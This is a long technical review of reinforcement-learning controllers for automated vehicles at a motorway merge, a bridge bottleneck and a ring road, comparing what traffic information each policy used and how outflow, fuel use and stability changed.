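Suppose the ramp vehicle is 80 metres from the junction at 10 m/s, so it arrives in 8 seconds. An automated car 160 metres away, behind traffic averaging 20 m/s, also arrives in 8 seconds and should start to open a gap. If the traffic ahead averages only 5 m/s, the car arrives after 32 seconds, long after the ramp vehicle has joined. If the car is 400 metres away and traffic averages 20 m/s, it arrives after 20 seconds. In both of these cases it has no reason to slow down for the ramp vehicle. The merging-car data are the same in all three cases, which would explain why they did not help cars that had only the core numbers.

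A car's own speed seems to be a poor substitute for the average speed. Merging-car data added only 11 vehicles an hour when cars had distance data, compared with 105 when they also had the average speed.

Features can also overlap, so that together they are worth less than the sum of their separate values. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) gives the example of a vehicle that follows two road signs, each with a different arrow and a different distance. Either feature is enough to identify the sign. The arrow and the distance receive equal Shapley values, although a vehicle that has read the arrow gains nothing from the distance. A high Shapley value therefore does not prove that a controller needs a feature, and testing whether it does requires retraining the controller without that feature.

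### How local the best policy was

The policy with all three additions is presumably the distributed policy with the same reward settings that nearly matched the central controller, because their results agree, including the error margins. This is an inference from the tables, as Cui and colleagues do not state which inputs the policies in the reward table had. They describe the approach as using no communication, yet introduce the additions as a way to give the cars system-level information.

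On-board sensors could not have supplied the average speed. Even with a clear view, sensors with a range of 200 metres would cover the whole stretch up to the junction only once the car was in the last 200 metres of the 600-metre approach. Further back, the car would need messages from other vehicles or roadside detectors.

Without the average speed, the best outflow is 1,675 vehicles an hour, which is 7.5 per cent above human traffic rather than 15 per cent. About half of the improvement therefore seems to depend on a measurement that the cars could not have made. Removing the average speed also widens the central controller's lead from about 7 vehicles an hour to 129, though some of that lead may come from the central controller's different reward.

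The reward table also gives some evidence that the full set's advantage was more than a lucky training run. All the policies in that table probably used the full set. If so, six different reward settings with an exit bonus gave outflows between 1,741 and 1,797, and even the lowest of these is higher than the outflow with any smaller set of features. But the collapse under the purely collective reward without a bonus shows that good information did not make up for a badly designed reward.

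More recent designs explicitly rely on such shared information. In Liu and colleagues' bottleneck controller, each automated car receives the number of vehicles, density, average speed and share of automated vehicles for its own and neighbouring lanes. In *Z-Merge*, a roadside unit sends the average speed and density of three zones (before the merge, at the merge and on the ramp) and the lengths of two queues.

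The tests of *Z-Merge* compared it with a rival method that used only local information. With 20 per cent of vehicles automated, 51 per cent of ramp vehicles merged without a collision or a stop under *Z-Merge*, compared with 39 per cent under the rival. With 5 per cent automated, the figures were 16 and 18 per cent, which is no real difference. The rival was a separately published design, so the results do not isolate the value of the roadside data. Liu and colleagues did not test their lane statistics separately either. The small table from 2021 is still more informative about which extra features helped than either newer study.

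### A feature that changes during training

Including the average speed, however, made learning less stable, and the average reward fell again late in training. Cui and colleagues attribute this to the rise in typical average speeds as the cars improve and congestion gives way to free flow. The network then has to respond to high values that it has rarely encountered in training. The distance to the junction does not cause this problem, because every car covers the full range of distances on every trip.

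This can only be part of the explanation. A car's own speed and the speed of the vehicle ahead also rise as traffic improves, and Cui and colleagues did not report that these made learning unstable. The average speed may be harder to learn from because it depends on many vehicles that the car barely influences. Close to the junction, where the average covers only one or two vehicles, it may also jump whenever one of them leaves the stretch.

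### The same policy without the average speed

Zhang and colleagues, four of whom had worked on the earlier study, left out the average speed. Their cars use eight numbers, the five core ones plus the distance and merging-car data, and the reward has the same weights and bonus as in the feature test. In that test, traffic flowed at 1,675 vehicles an hour when cars used these eight numbers. Zhang and colleagues looked for better training conditions instead of adding information.

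They trained 30 policies, one for each combination of three main-road inflows (1,650, 1,850 and 2,000 vehicles an hour), five shares of automated cars (10, 30, 50, 80 and 100 per cent) and two ways of placing those cars (evenly or at random). They then tested the policies at inflows from 1,600 to 2,000 vehicles an hour, with up to 40 per cent of cars automated. The most robust policy was trained at the highest inflow, with 30 per cent of cars automated and placed at random.

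Random placement in training gave better results even on test roads where the automated cars were evenly spaced. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because it exposes the policy to more varied situations. In training, an automated car rarely meets another when the penetration rate is low, and rarely has to drive without others nearby when the rate is high.

The chosen policy was significantly better than human traffic once at least 1 per cent of vehicles were automated. At 2,000 vehicles an hour, that is one automated car every three minutes. In congested human traffic a vehicle covers this road in less than two minutes, so much of the time there would be no automated car on it. Significance here means only that 100 simulated runs were enough to detect a difference, which is probably small at 1 per cent.

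The policy also worked on a road with two main lanes, although it was trained on a road with only one. Automated cars drove only in the right-hand lane, next to the ramp, where they made up 10 to 40 per cent of the traffic. Outflow rose by about 4 per cent and speed roughly doubled. With less congestion on the right, fewer drivers moved to the left lane, where their lane changes would have started new waves.

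Zhang and colleagues connect these results to density, the number of vehicles per metre of road. A stretch of road carries the most traffic at a certain critical density, and their policy moves traffic towards it by slowing the cars it controls when there is congestion ahead. The gaps to the vehicles ahead and behind give a car a rough measure of the density around it, which may be why local features work so well on a road with one bottleneck.

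Zhang and colleagues also tested the policy with a second ramp 200, 400, 600 or 800 metres beyond the first and a main inflow of 1,800 vehicles an hour. The policy beat human drivers at every distance, but its advantage was smaller when the ramps were closer together. Congestion at a nearby second ramp interferes with traffic at the first, and even with the extra features, cars approaching the first ramp cannot observe that congestion. When the ramps are farther apart, each merge works almost like a single one.

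In the simplified traffic model that Zhang and colleagues fitted to their simulations, 100 metres of lane hold at most 14 vehicles. A standing queue therefore reaches back from the second ramp to the first with 28 vehicles if the ramps are 200 metres apart, and with 112 if they are 800 metres apart.

The average speed in Cui and colleagues' feature test would probably not have solved this problem, because it covers only the road up to the next junction. A queue at the second ramp would not change that average until the queue reached the first ramp. A car approaching the first ramp needs to know the speed or density of traffic beyond it. Neither study tested such a feature.

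### Choosing a feature

A designer first has to find out what would measure the feature while the car is driving, and how late or incomplete the data would be. Of the three features added at the merge, only the distance is always available without a message.

Late data can still be useful. In *SIGN-MAPPO*, Fan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) simulated automated cars at an intersection without traffic lights and delayed the data on other vehicles' positions and speeds by up to 180 milliseconds, or dropped up to half of the updates. The collision rate and the share of vehicles that got across hardly changed, though crossings took somewhat longer. Each car kept the last valid record of every other vehicle and reconsidered its decision ten times a second. An average speed changes more slowly than one vehicle's position, so data on it should stay useful after longer delays.

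Accurate data don't help a car that would do the same without them. *The Search for Relevance* (2025) therefore proposes a rule that a vehicle should report a detected object only if the object can influence the receiver's driving decisions and no other vehicle has already reported it. *Semantic and Task-Oriented V2X Communications* (2026) applies the rule to a vehicle that detects six objects at an intersection. Four are leaving and cannot affect either receiver, so the vehicle reports only the other two.

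Other vehicles' intentions often change the best action, and sensors cannot measure a manoeuvre before it starts. In *SIGN-MAPPO*, automated cars send each other their choice to stop or go before they act. When Fan and colleagues removed this exchange, the share of vehicles that got across fell from 97.5 to 90.8 per cent, and the share involved in collisions rose from 0.10 to 1.22 per cent.

Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2025), in *Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination*, studied lane changes on a simulated motorway, where a car asks a neighbour in the next lane to slow down and make room. When cars assumed that the vehicles around them would hold their speed, 57 per cent of these manoeuvres succeeded in lighter traffic and 41 per cent in denser traffic. When they used those vehicles' planned movements instead, 85 and 79 per cent succeeded. The plans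 probably don't explain all of the improvement, because the cars that used them also took account of all vehicles up to 500 metres ahead, while the others considered only their nearest neighbours. The simulation also calculated most of the planned movements with the same formulas that moved the vehicles, so they were more accurate than real broadcasts would be.

The value of a feature also depends on how busy the road is. In *Resolve Highway Conflict in Multi-Autonomous Vehicle Controls with Local State Attention*, Ta, Le and colleagues (2025) removed features one group at a time from cars at a simulated two-lane merge. In light and medium traffic, the cars learned well with incomplete information. In the heaviest traffic, with six automated and six human-driven cars, removing the speeds of neighbouring vehicles made learning much harder. Adding the neighbours' angles of travel also hurt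 learning. The angles were largely redundant, since the cars already had each neighbour's speed along and across the road.

Removing the neighbours' exact positions made no difference, which is surprising for a merge. The cars still received data only on the nearest vehicles, so the data may still have indicated roughly where those vehicles were. Ta and colleagues also varied how many vehicles each car could observe. Smaller numbers worked better in light traffic and larger ones in dense traffic, so a list of features tuned in light traffic may be too short for dense traffic.

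A feature should also keep its meaning as the policy improves. One way to check this is to compare its values with human drivers and with the finished policy. On the merge road, the average speed of all traffic is 7.3 m/s with human drivers and 15.9 m/s with the finished policy. If the two sets of values hardly overlap, the policy needs to train on both until the end, or it may lose the ability to handle a jam that it no longer causes. Training in heavy traffic may provide both. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their highest inflow worked best because it produced both dense and sparse stretches of road. They did not test that inflow with the average speed among the inputs, where it might have helped most.

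## The Bay Bridge bottleneck: on-board radar against counts of the traffic ahead

Neither of the merge studies gave the cars any measurement of the traffic beyond the junction. *Optimizing Mixed Autonomy Traffic Flow With Decentralized Autonomous Vehicles and Multi-Agent RL* (Vinitsky, Lichtle and colleagues, 2020; journal version 2023) tested such measurements at a larger bottleneck. Each automated car decides for itself, using a copy of a shared policy. Most of the policies tested use a count of the vehicles in the bottleneck, but one uses only what radar, cameras and a position fix could provide.

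The road is a scaled-down model of the San Francisco-Oakland Bay Bridge, where 15 lanes beyond the toll plaza narrow to eight and then to five. The model narrows from four lanes to two and then to one. It has between 20 and 200 automated cars, depending on the penetration rate, so they can obstruct each other far more than the one or two at the merge could.

With only human drivers, the model road can handle inflows of up to 2,300 vehicles an hour. Above 2,500, congestion is almost certain, and it clears only if the inflow stays low for a long time. During congestion, outflow settles at about 1,550 vehicles an hour. This is a loss of about a third, compared with 2 to 25 per cent in published measurements from real roads, so controllers probably have more lost flow to recover in the model than they would on an actual bridge.

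The automated cars prevent the queue by acting as moving ramp meters. Each can stop at the entrance to the bottleneck, hold back the human drivers behind it, and go when there is room. Vinitsky and colleagues switched off lane changing in most of their tests, so nobody could drive around a waiting car.

### The traffic-light rule

Flow Project's *Bottleneck Control* (2018), an earlier demonstration on the same kind of model road, notes that the real bridge already uses ramp metering. When 10 per cent of the demonstration's vehicles were automated, outflow at high inflows rose by 25 per cent, about as much as it did with traffic lights.

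For the 2020 study, the researchers compared their cars with lights that follow a rule called ALINEA, which dates from 1991. Papageorgiou, Hadj-Salem and Blosseville, in *ALINEA*, developed it for motorway ramps:

$$r(k) = r(k-1) + K_R\,[\hat o - o(k)]$$

Here $r(k)$ is the number of vehicles per hour that the light admits in interval $k$. The occupancy $o(k)$ is the percentage of time that a vehicle covers a detector just past the merge, and $\hat o$ is its target. On a Paris ring road, the target was 29 per cent and $K_R$ was 70 vehicles an hour. If occupancy rose to 32 per cent, the light would admit 210 fewer vehicles an hour than in the previous interval.

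The rule needs only one detector and no forecast. If more traffic arrives on the main road, occupancy rises and the light admits fewer cars. Papageorgiou and colleagues used occupancy because flow alone does not reveal congestion. The feedback also corrects for steady equipment errors, as it did in Paris, where the signals missed the ordered ramp flow by an average of about 180 vehicles an hour.

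Spiliopoulou, Papamichail and Papageorgiou (2010), in *Toll Plaza Merging Traffic Control for Throughput Maximization*, applied the idea to toll plazas by keeping the number of vehicles in the merge area near a critical value. Vinitsky and colleagues use a version of this:

$$q_{k+1} = \max\big\{q_{\min},\ \min\big[q_{\max},\ q_k + K(n_{\text{crit}} - \hat n)\big]\big\}, \qquad c_k = \frac{7200\,L}{q_k}$$

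The permitted inflow $q_k$, in vehicles per hour, is updated every 30 seconds. It rises when $\hat n$, the average number of vehicles in the bottleneck over the last 25 seconds, is below the target $n_{\text{crit}}$, and falls when $\hat n$ is above the target. $K$ sets the strength of the correction, and the limits of 200 and 14,400 stop $q$ from drifting too far. With $K = 20$ and a target of 8 vehicles, an average of 12 would lower the permitted inflow by 80 vehicles an hour at the next update.

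The second formula converts the permitted inflow into the light's cycle length in seconds, for $L$ lanes. Each green phase lasts four seconds and lets two vehicles per lane through, so an inflow of 2,000 vehicles per hour on four lanes requires a cycle of 14.4 seconds.

The researchers also programmed automated cars to follow this rule, with $c_k$ as the time a car waits at the entrance. The rule worked less well this way than with lights, because a light can release two vehicles at a time, while an automated car that sets off also releases the human drivers behind it. At penetration rate $p$, an average of $1/p - 1$ human drivers follow each automated car, which is 19 at 5 per cent and 1.5 at 40 per cent.

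To supply 500 vehicles an hour, a lane must release a group of 20 every 144 seconds, or a group of 2.5 every 18 seconds. A group of 20 can congest the bottleneck even if the hourly average is right. When few cars are automated, those cars must therefore keep the average inflow well below what lights could allow.

### What the cars could observe

All the learned policies receive the car's own speed, its position and the time it has been standing still. Vinitsky and colleagues combined these with three sets of inputs:

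- "Minimal" contains the speed and distance of the vehicle ahead, the number of vehicles in the bottleneck, and the waiting time that the hand-designed rule would order.
- "Radar" contains the speed and distance of the nearest vehicle ahead and the nearest behind in every lane, up to eight vehicles on the four-lane approach.
- "Aggregate" contains the number of vehicles in the bottleneck and the average speeds on the approach, in the bottleneck and on the road beyond it.

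Despite its name, the minimal set does not amount to local-only control, because the count has to come from roadside equipment.

The radar set is much closer to local-only control, but it gives the cars more information than real radar could. The simulated radar has unlimited range, and other vehicles never block its view. The cars also seem to know which vehicles around them are automated, because the researchers describe an input that marks each vehicle as automated or human-driven. Radar cannot measure that, so a real car would need a message or a visible marking.

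The policy chooses an acceleration every 2.5 seconds, but the car follows it only on the approach to the bottleneck. Every car receives the same reward, proportional to the number of vehicles that have just left the road. For each of the main input combinations and penetration rates, the researchers trained 35 policies at an inflow of 2,400 vehicles an hour, each from a different random starting point, and kept the best one.

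### Richer inputs and more automated cars

The table gives the outflow in vehicles per hour at an inflow of 3,500, with the spread between test runs.

| Share of vehicles automated | Minimal | Minimal + aggregate | Radar + aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,803 ± 83 | 1,813 ± 114 | 1,817 ± 80 |
| 10% | 1,829 ± 46 | 1,863 ± 76 | 1,888 ± 47 |
| 20% | 1,811 ± 29 | 1,897 ± 46 | 1,980 ± 48 |
| 40% | 1,878 ± 40 | 1,910 ± 46 | 2,034 ± 45 |

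When 5 per cent of cars were automated, the inputs made practically no difference. All three policies raised outflow by 16 or 17 per cent over the 1,550 vehicles an hour of human traffic. At 40 per cent, the gain over human traffic was 21 per cent with the minimal inputs and 31 per cent with radar and aggregate data. The increase from 5 to 40 per cent added 75 vehicles an hour with the minimal inputs and 217 with radar and aggregate data.

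One plausible reason is that when 5 per cent of vehicles are automated, each automated car decides only whether to hold or release a group of about 20 vehicles, and a count of the traffic ahead is enough to time that. At 40 per cent the groups are smaller, so the cars can meter traffic more finely. But several automated cars may then be waiting side by side, and a car with the minimal inputs cannot observe whether its neighbours are about to go. Vinitsky and colleagues say they have only circumstantial evidence that the cars coordinate with their neighbours.

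At 40 per cent, adding average speeds to the minimal inputs increased flow by 32 vehicles an hour. Replacing the minimal inputs with the radar inputs, while keeping the aggregate data, added another 124. Most of the additional benefit therefore came from data about nearby vehicles, which on-board sensors could largely provide, but this held only for cars that also had the count. At 20 per cent, the two steps added about the same amount, 86 and 83 vehicles an hour.

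Autonomous cars using radar and aggregate data matched the ALINEA traffic lights at 40 per cent penetration. The lights need only the traffic count, which the cars need too. A road operator could therefore do without the lights, but would still have to pay for detectors, plus a transmitter to send the count to the cars.

The study did not include a central controller for the cars. *From sim-to-real* (Vinitsky, 2022), a doctoral thesis, describes earlier tests in which one controller received average speeds and positions for each lane and section of a similar road, and adjusted the maximum speed of the automated cars there. With 10 per cent of vehicles automated, the best of four learning algorithms raised outflow by 33 per cent, from 1,023 to 1,360 vehicles an hour. The independent cars with radar and aggregate data raised outflow by 22 per cent at the same level of automation.

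These percentages do not show that central control is better. The inflow in the earlier tests was only 1,900 vehicles an hour, the road became congested at about 1,500 instead of 2,300, and outflow typically varied by 200 or more between runs. One of the algorithms had also learned to block a lane, which reduced conflicts at the merge and raised outflow but delayed everyone in that lane.

### Driving without the count

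Vinitsky and colleagues trained a policy on the radar inputs alone to test whether the cars needed roadside equipment. When 10 per cent of vehicles were autonomous, outflow was about 100 vehicles an hour lower than with the aggregate data, but still well above that of human-driven traffic.

The comparison probably exaggerates the value of the aggregate data. The policy that used those data was the best of 35 training runs, while the radar-only policy came from a single, shorter run. If results across training runs are roughly normally distributed, the best of 35 will on average be about two standard deviations above a typical run. A standard deviation of 50 vehicles an hour would be enough to produce the whole gap. The researchers also list the radar-only policy's penetration rate as 5 per cent in their training settings, but present the result as one for 10 per cent.

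In the thesis, Vinitsky judges radar alone less favourably. He leaves it out of the main comparison on the grounds that some information about the state of the bottleneck was critical for good performance. In the same chapter, however, he presents the radar-only result as evidence that cars could manage the bottleneck with existing sensors.

Vinitsky and colleagues offer three explanations of how cars might cope without the count, and could not establish which is right:

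- There may be a good strategy that does not depend on the number of vehicles in the bottleneck.
- A car may infer the number from the vehicles it can observe. A stopped vehicle in the bottleneck suggests congestion, and a fast one suggests free flow.
- The cars may signal to each other through their movements. For example, a speed of 2 to 3 m/s could mean that the bottleneck holds up to five vehicles, and 3 to 4 m/s that it holds six to ten.

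The first explanation is plausible because the inflow in training was always 2,400 vehicles an hour, and the radar inputs include a clock and the time the car has been stopped. A car could learn to wait for a fixed time, like a traffic light on a timer. Testing the policy with a very different inflow, or removing the clock, would help check this.

More recent work gives some support to the second. Liu, Xie and Xiong (2026), in *Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with a Physics-Informed World Model*, reconstruct the density and average speed of each section of a road near an on-ramp from what automated cars observed and did over time. Adding the physics of traffic flow made the reconstruction more accurate. However, the reconstruction combines the histories of all the automated cars and is used only for training. A single car on the model bridge had much less information, since its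 policy's only memory was how long the car had been stopped.

Signalling through movement seems the least likely of the three at 10 per cent penetration. If the automated cars are placed at random, the nearest vehicles ahead in all four lanes are human-driven about two-thirds of the time, so an automated car would then have no other automated car to read a signal from.

### Why a shared reward can teach cars to wait

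All the cars receive the same reward at the same moment, but each stops collecting rewards when it leaves the road. As at the merge, this gives a car a reason to stay, so the cars' interests are not identical. Vinitsky and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two vehicles choose once whether to enter the bottleneck or wait. The table lists the first vehicle's reward, then the second's.

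| Choices | Rewards continue after leaving | Rewards stop on leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Both go | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first goes | 2, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Only the second goes | 2, 2 | 2, 0 |
| Both wait | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If both vehicles go, they cause congestion. The best outcome is for one to go and the other to wait, which keeps traffic flowing well. When vehicles keep receiving rewards after leaving, this outcome is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither vehicle can gain by changing its choice alone. Both waiting is not an equilibrium, because either vehicle could earn a reward of 2 by going.

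Suppose the other vehicle goes with probability $p$. When rewards continue, going earns $2 - p$ on average and waiting earns $2p$, so going is better if $p$ is below two-thirds. When rewards stop on leaving, going earns $p$ and waiting still earns $2p$, so waiting is better unless $p = 0$, when the two are equal.

It is now an equilibrium for both vehicles to wait, although a weak one, because a vehicle that went instead would lose nothing. It is still an equilibrium for one to go while the other waits, but the vehicle that goes earns zero and has no reason to keep choosing to go. A learning algorithm will tend to reinforce waiting, because the vehicles that wait collect the rewards. The cars at the merge had a similar problem when Cui and colleagues gave them a purely collective reward without an exit bonus.

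As a remedy, Vinitsky and colleagues sent each departing car back to the start of the road during training, so that it continued to benefit from good traffic flow. They turned this rerouting off for the tests because cars might learn to exploit their repeated trips. They decided against rewarding cars that had already left, because a car that left early would then collect many rewards for traffic it had hardly influenced, which makes learning harder.

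Even with rerouting, metering is difficult to learn. A car receives no reward for entering the bottleneck until at least 20 steps, or 50 seconds, later. Once the bottleneck is congested, a single car that holds back has almost no effect, so the cars rarely learn that congestion can be cleared. In the example training runs, good policies scored about 10 points, cars that never paused scored slightly over 8, and cars that mostly stood still scored less than 2. The gain from learning to wait for the right length of time is therefore modest, and smaller than the loss from waiting too long.

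### One policy for all penetration rates

The right waiting time depends on what share of cars are automated. Suppose the bottleneck becomes congested whenever more than 11 vehicles enter. If 10 per cent are automated, each automated car and the drivers behind it form a group of 10 on average, so only one group can go at a time. At 20 per cent, the groups average five vehicles, and two can go together. A policy trained at 10 per cent is therefore too cautious at 40 per cent, where it did considerably worse in tests than a policy trained for that rate.

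A road operator could estimate the current penetration rate and tell the cars which policy to use, but this would be one more piece of shared information. Vinitsky and colleagues tried to avoid it by training "universal" policies on simulated runs, each with a penetration rate drawn at random between 5 and 40 per cent. With radar and aggregate data, the universal policy produced an outflow of about 1,850 vehicles an hour at every rate, so it was reliable but gained little from additional automated cars.

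With the minimal and aggregate inputs, the universal policy let through about 100 fewer vehicles an hour than the specialised one at 5 per cent penetration, but 250 more at high penetration rates. The gain is surprising because the specialised policy used the same inputs, was trained for exactly those conditions and was the best of 35 runs, while the universal policy came from a single, shorter run.

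This is probably because the specialised policies for high penetration rates were far from optimal. Training at 40 per cent was very unstable, and the researchers doubt that those policies are close to optimal. The 250 vehicles an hour is also more than the difference of 156 between the poorest and richest inputs at 40 per cent. Part of the apparent benefit of richer information at high penetration rates may therefore come from differences in how well training went.

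Controllers that send speed limits to cars face the same uncertainty. *Dynamic Speed Limit Control of Connected Automated Vehicles in Freeway Networks* (2026) reports that a controller that plans for a single expected share of connected automated vehicles can overestimate its effect on traffic if fewer cars than expected respond, and tends to react after congestion has begun. Planning for several possible shares kept traffic more stable.

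### Shorter radar range and lane changes

Vinitsky and colleagues also limited the radar of trained policies to 140 metres and then to 20 metres. For each vehicle out of range, the policy received default values describing a human-driven vehicle travelling at 5 m/s at the limit of the range. The universal policies still performed fairly well, which suggests that they relied more on the aggregate data than on data about individual vehicles.

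All the policies in this test could also use the count of traffic ahead. The researchers did not limit the radar's range for the radar-only policy, where a limit would matter most. They also did not simulate blocked views.

Lane changing caused more serious problems. When the researchers allowed it without retraining the policies, outflow fell sharply at low penetration rates. Human drivers moved into whichever lane was flowing, so the automated cars could no longer restrict the inflow. The loss was smaller at high penetration rates, because another automated car soon reached the front of each lane. SUMO's vehicles change lanes instantly, unlike real ones, which may exaggerate the problem. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest painting lines that forbid lane changes at the bottleneck, which would be fairly cheap.

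Automated cars might also prevent these manoeuvres by lining up across the lanes, but the researchers' first attempts to train with lane changing allowed gave weak results. The central controllers in Vinitsky's thesis did learn with lane changing allowed, and the best raised average outflow by 21 per cent, from 1,135 to 1,378 vehicles an hour. The gain on the same road without lane changes was 33 per cent, but both figures are uncertain because results varied widely between runs. Newer controllers, such as the one in *World-Model-Guided Plan Search for Cooperative Mixed-Traffic Control at Bottlenecks* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), give cars in different lanes explicit roles in a joint plan.

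## Ring road and Interstate 210: being told the speed ahead or inferring it

Vinitsky and colleagues could not establish whether their radar-only cars inferred the state of the bottleneck from the vehicles around them. Experiments on a circular track and on a simulated mile of Interstate 210 in Los Angeles test this kind of inference more directly. In both, the missing information is a speed that all the traffic could hold without stopping.

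### One controlled car on a ring

Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, put 21 or 22 real cars on a single-lane ring 260 metres long. In two of the three experiments, a computer controlled the speed of one car while a trained driver steered it. University of Arizona employees drove the others. The researchers told them to drive as if in rush-hour traffic and to catch up whenever a gap opened, so that they would not smooth out the waves themselves. A camera in the middle of the ring tracked every car, and loggers recorded fuel consumption.

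Stop-and-go waves appeared in all three experiments, between 55 and 161 seconds after the start, although the road had no merge and nobody changed lanes. The researchers let each wave run for at least 45 seconds before trying to remove it.

Their first controller, FollowerStopper, works like a cruise control. It holds a desired speed $U$ and commands a lower speed only when the vehicle ahead is too close:

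$$v^{\text{cmd}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{for gaps up to } \Delta x_1 \\ \lambda_1 v & \text{between } \Delta x_1 \text{ and } \Delta x_2 \\ (1-\lambda_2)\,v+\lambda_2\,U & \text{between } \Delta x_2 \text{ and } \Delta x_3 \\ U & \text{beyond } \Delta x_3 \end{cases}$$

$$\lambda_k = \frac{\Delta x-\Delta x_k}{\Delta x_{k+1}-\Delta x_k}, \qquad \Delta x_k = \Delta x_k^0 + \frac{c^2}{2d_k}$$

Here $\Delta x$ is the gap to the vehicle ahead, and $v$ is the lower of that vehicle's speed and $U$. The fraction $\lambda_k$ rises from 0 to 1 as the gap widens from one boundary to the next. The closing speed $c$ is zero when the gap is steady or growing. The three boundaries are 4.5, 5.25 and 6 metres when $c$ is zero and increase as $c$ rises, with $d_k$ set to 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 m/s² respectively.

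Suppose the desired speed is 7.5 m/s and the controlled car is travelling at that speed behind a vehicle doing 5 m/s. The boundaries are then at about 6.6, 8.4 and 12.3 metres. With a gap of 15 metres, the commanded speed stays at 7.5 m/s. It falls to about 6 m/s at 10 metres and just over 1 m/s at 7 metres. When the vehicle ahead speeds up after a wave, the controlled car does not try to keep up with it, so the gap grows. The car uses up that space the next time the vehicle ahead slows, so the drivers behind it hardly have to brake.

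On-board sensors can measure everything in the formula except $U$. In the experiment, the researchers chose $U$ by observing the traffic and changed it in steps. On a public road, some other source has to supply it, as a central speed planner did in the later 100-car test on Interstate 24.

| Desired speed | Spread of speeds (standard deviation, m/s) | Fuel (litres/100 km) | Hard braking (events per vehicle per km) | Flow (vehicles/h) |
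|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control, wave present | 3.31 | 24.6 | 8.58 | 1,827 |
| 6.5 m/s | 1.69 | 18.0 | 3.45 | 1,780 |
| 7.0 m/s | 0.67 | 15.0 | 0.21 | 1,915 |
| 7.5 m/s | 0.64 | 14.1 | 0.12 | 2,085 |
| 8.0 m/s | 1.56 | 17.7 | 2.50 | 1,952 |
| 7.5 m/s again | 1.14 | 16.7 | 0.31 | 1,938 |

At 7.5 m/s, the desired speed almost exactly matched the average speed of the traffic, and the controlled car no longer needed to slow down. At 8 m/s it kept catching up with the vehicle ahead and braking, and the wave returned. The second period at 7.5 m/s gave worse figures than the first because the car had to start by removing that wave. The order of the settings therefore affects the results in the table, and the poor result at 6.5 m/s may partly reflect the original wave.

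In the second experiment, a trained driver controlled the car's speed without automation. An observer calculated the average speed of the previous lap and told the driver to hold 14 and later 16 miles per hour, or less if safety required it. Fuel consumption fell by 22 per cent and hard braking by 76 per cent. Much of the benefit therefore came from knowing the right speed and letting a gap open.

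### Estimating the speed from the car's own driving

The third experiment removed the observer. Stern and colleagues used a proportional-integral (PI) controller with saturation, which takes the car's own average speed over the last 38 seconds as the desired speed, about the time it needs for one lap. It then sets a target:

$$v^{\text{target}} = U + 1\ \text{m/s} \times \min\left\{\max\left[\frac{\Delta x - 7\ \text{m}}{23\ \text{m}},\,0\right],\,1\right\}, \qquad U = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} v_j$$

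The $v_j$ are the car's last $m$ speed measurements. Up to a gap of 7 metres, the target speed equals their average. The target then rises gradually with the gap, and at 30 metres the car aims to go 1 m/s faster than the average to catch up. At short gaps the controller ignores the target and matches the speed of the vehicle ahead. This is local-only control, since every number comes from the car itself.

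| Control of the one car | Source of the desired speed | Spread of speeds | Fuel | Hard braking | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FollowerStopper | Observers | −81% | −43% | −99% | +14% |
| Trained driver | Observer | −50% | −22% | −76% | +10% |
| PI controller | Own past speed | −55% | −28% | −74% | −2.5% |

The table compares the best of five FollowerStopper periods with the only period of PI control, so it may overstate FollowerStopper's large advantage. The PI period includes the time the controller spent removing the original wave and a second wave that formed later. Each experiment ran only once, and the third had an extra car on the ring.

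A fairer comparison is with FollowerStopper at desired speeds of 6.5 and 8 m/s, where fuel consumption fell by 27 and 28 per cent. Giving the car a speed that was wrong by 0.5 to 1 m/s reduced fuel consumption about as much as letting it estimate the speed itself. Being told the speed had a large advantage only when that speed was close to the right one.

The speeds measured in the third experiment suggest that the car's own estimate of its target speed was too low. Traffic averaged about 7.1 m/s before the wave formed, 5.8 m/s with the wave, and 5.6 m/s under the PI controller. A car that averages its own speed while driving through a wave measures how fast traffic is moving, which is slower than it could move without the wave. The catch-up term can raise the speed only slowly. An outside observer who knew the earlier speed could have given the car a better target.

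### Why a ring makes inference easy

On a ring without overtaking, the car can estimate the average speed of all the cars from its own past speed. Over a period $T$, the average speeds of two cars can differ only by the change in the distance between them, divided by $T$. That change is always less than 260 metres, so over ten minutes their averages differ by less than 0.44 m/s. A 38-second window doesn't guarantee such a close match, but it probably covers at least one full wave. If the wave travels backwards at 15 km/h and the car averages 6 m/s, the car meets the wave about every 25 seconds.

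A ring also brings the car back to the same traffic. On an open road, its past speed describes a stretch it has already left. A car that has driven at 100 km/h for the last 38 seconds and then reaches a queue will estimate far too high a speed ahead.

Wu and colleagues compared these controllers with learned ones on a simulated ring of 22 cars. On a 260-metre ring, smooth traffic could have moved at 4.82 m/s, but FollowerStopper removed the waves only with a desired speed of at most 4.15 m/s. At higher desired speeds it often failed, even well below 4.82 m/s. The PI controller, tuned for the same ring length, lost nearly all its effect on shorter rings, where traffic was denser. *Car-following Models and Congestion Control with Followerstopper on a Ring-Road* (2025) reports a simulation in which FollowerStopper still removed waves when the human drivers reacted with a delay, by keeping a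 larger gap than the average 10 metres.

The learned controllers of Wu and colleagues received only the car's own speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead and that vehicle's relative speed. They brought traffic close to the theoretical best speed at every density tested, including some outside the training range. One controller had no memory and only two layers of three artificial neurons. Another, with memory, settled the traffic faster, but the final speeds were nearly the same. Training took about 24 hours instead of six when a controller received information on every vehicle.

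It is surprising that a car can find the right speed for each ring without being told the density or remembering anything. A likely explanation is that the ring does the calculation. If $n-1$ human drivers each keep a spacing $s(v)$ at steady speed $v$, and the controlled car keeps a spacing $g(v)$, then

$$(n-1)\,s(v) + g(v) = L,$$

where $L$ is the length of the ring. Since both spacings grow with speed, only one speed fits. The controlled car can follow a fixed relation between its speed and its gap, and the closed road determines where everyone settles. On an open road the spacings do not have to add up to anything, so this source of information disappears.

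### What a single car can and cannot steer

The same constraint appears in a proof by Zheng, Wang and Li (2018), in *Smoothing Traffic Flow via Control of Autonomous Vehicles*. They described a ring of $n$ vehicles by $2n$ numbers, the spacing and speed of each vehicle, and asked which of these one car could control through its own acceleration. A system is controllable if some sequence of inputs can take it from any state to any other. It is stabilisable if the parts the inputs cannot change do not grow.

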